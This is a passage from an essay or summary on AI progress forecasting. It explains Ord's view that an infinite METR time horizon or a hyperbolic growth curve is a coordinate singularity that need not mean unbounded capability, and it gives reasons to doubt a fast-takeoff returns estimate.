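| 5 | 0 | infinite |

The last column is an exact hyperbola that goes to infinity in year 5, but this only means that the machine stops making mistakes then. Perfect reliability is hard to achieve but, unlike infinite computing power, not physically impossible. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole had an infinity at its outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates.

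METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, is a measure of this kind. An infinite time horizon would mean only that the AI can do the kinds of computer tasks in METR's tests perfectly, at any length. The AI might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power. The time horizon also measures how long tasks are, not how fast the AI works, so Ord doubts that its rise would shorten the rounds of research. This is a reason to be cautious about Tadepalli's estimate of 3.45 for the returns to research on capability, which relies on how quickly the time horizon has grown.

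If A becomes infinite on some date, log A becomes infinite on the same date. So the dispute over whether chess ratings should count as linear or exponential progress doesn't affect whether chess programs are heading for an infinity, although it does affect whether their growth looks faster than exponential.

Ord thinks AI performance could level off on work whose quality is hard to judge, however much effective compute is available. The growth described by the software equations could then follow a hyperbola very far while AI still did worse than people at such work.
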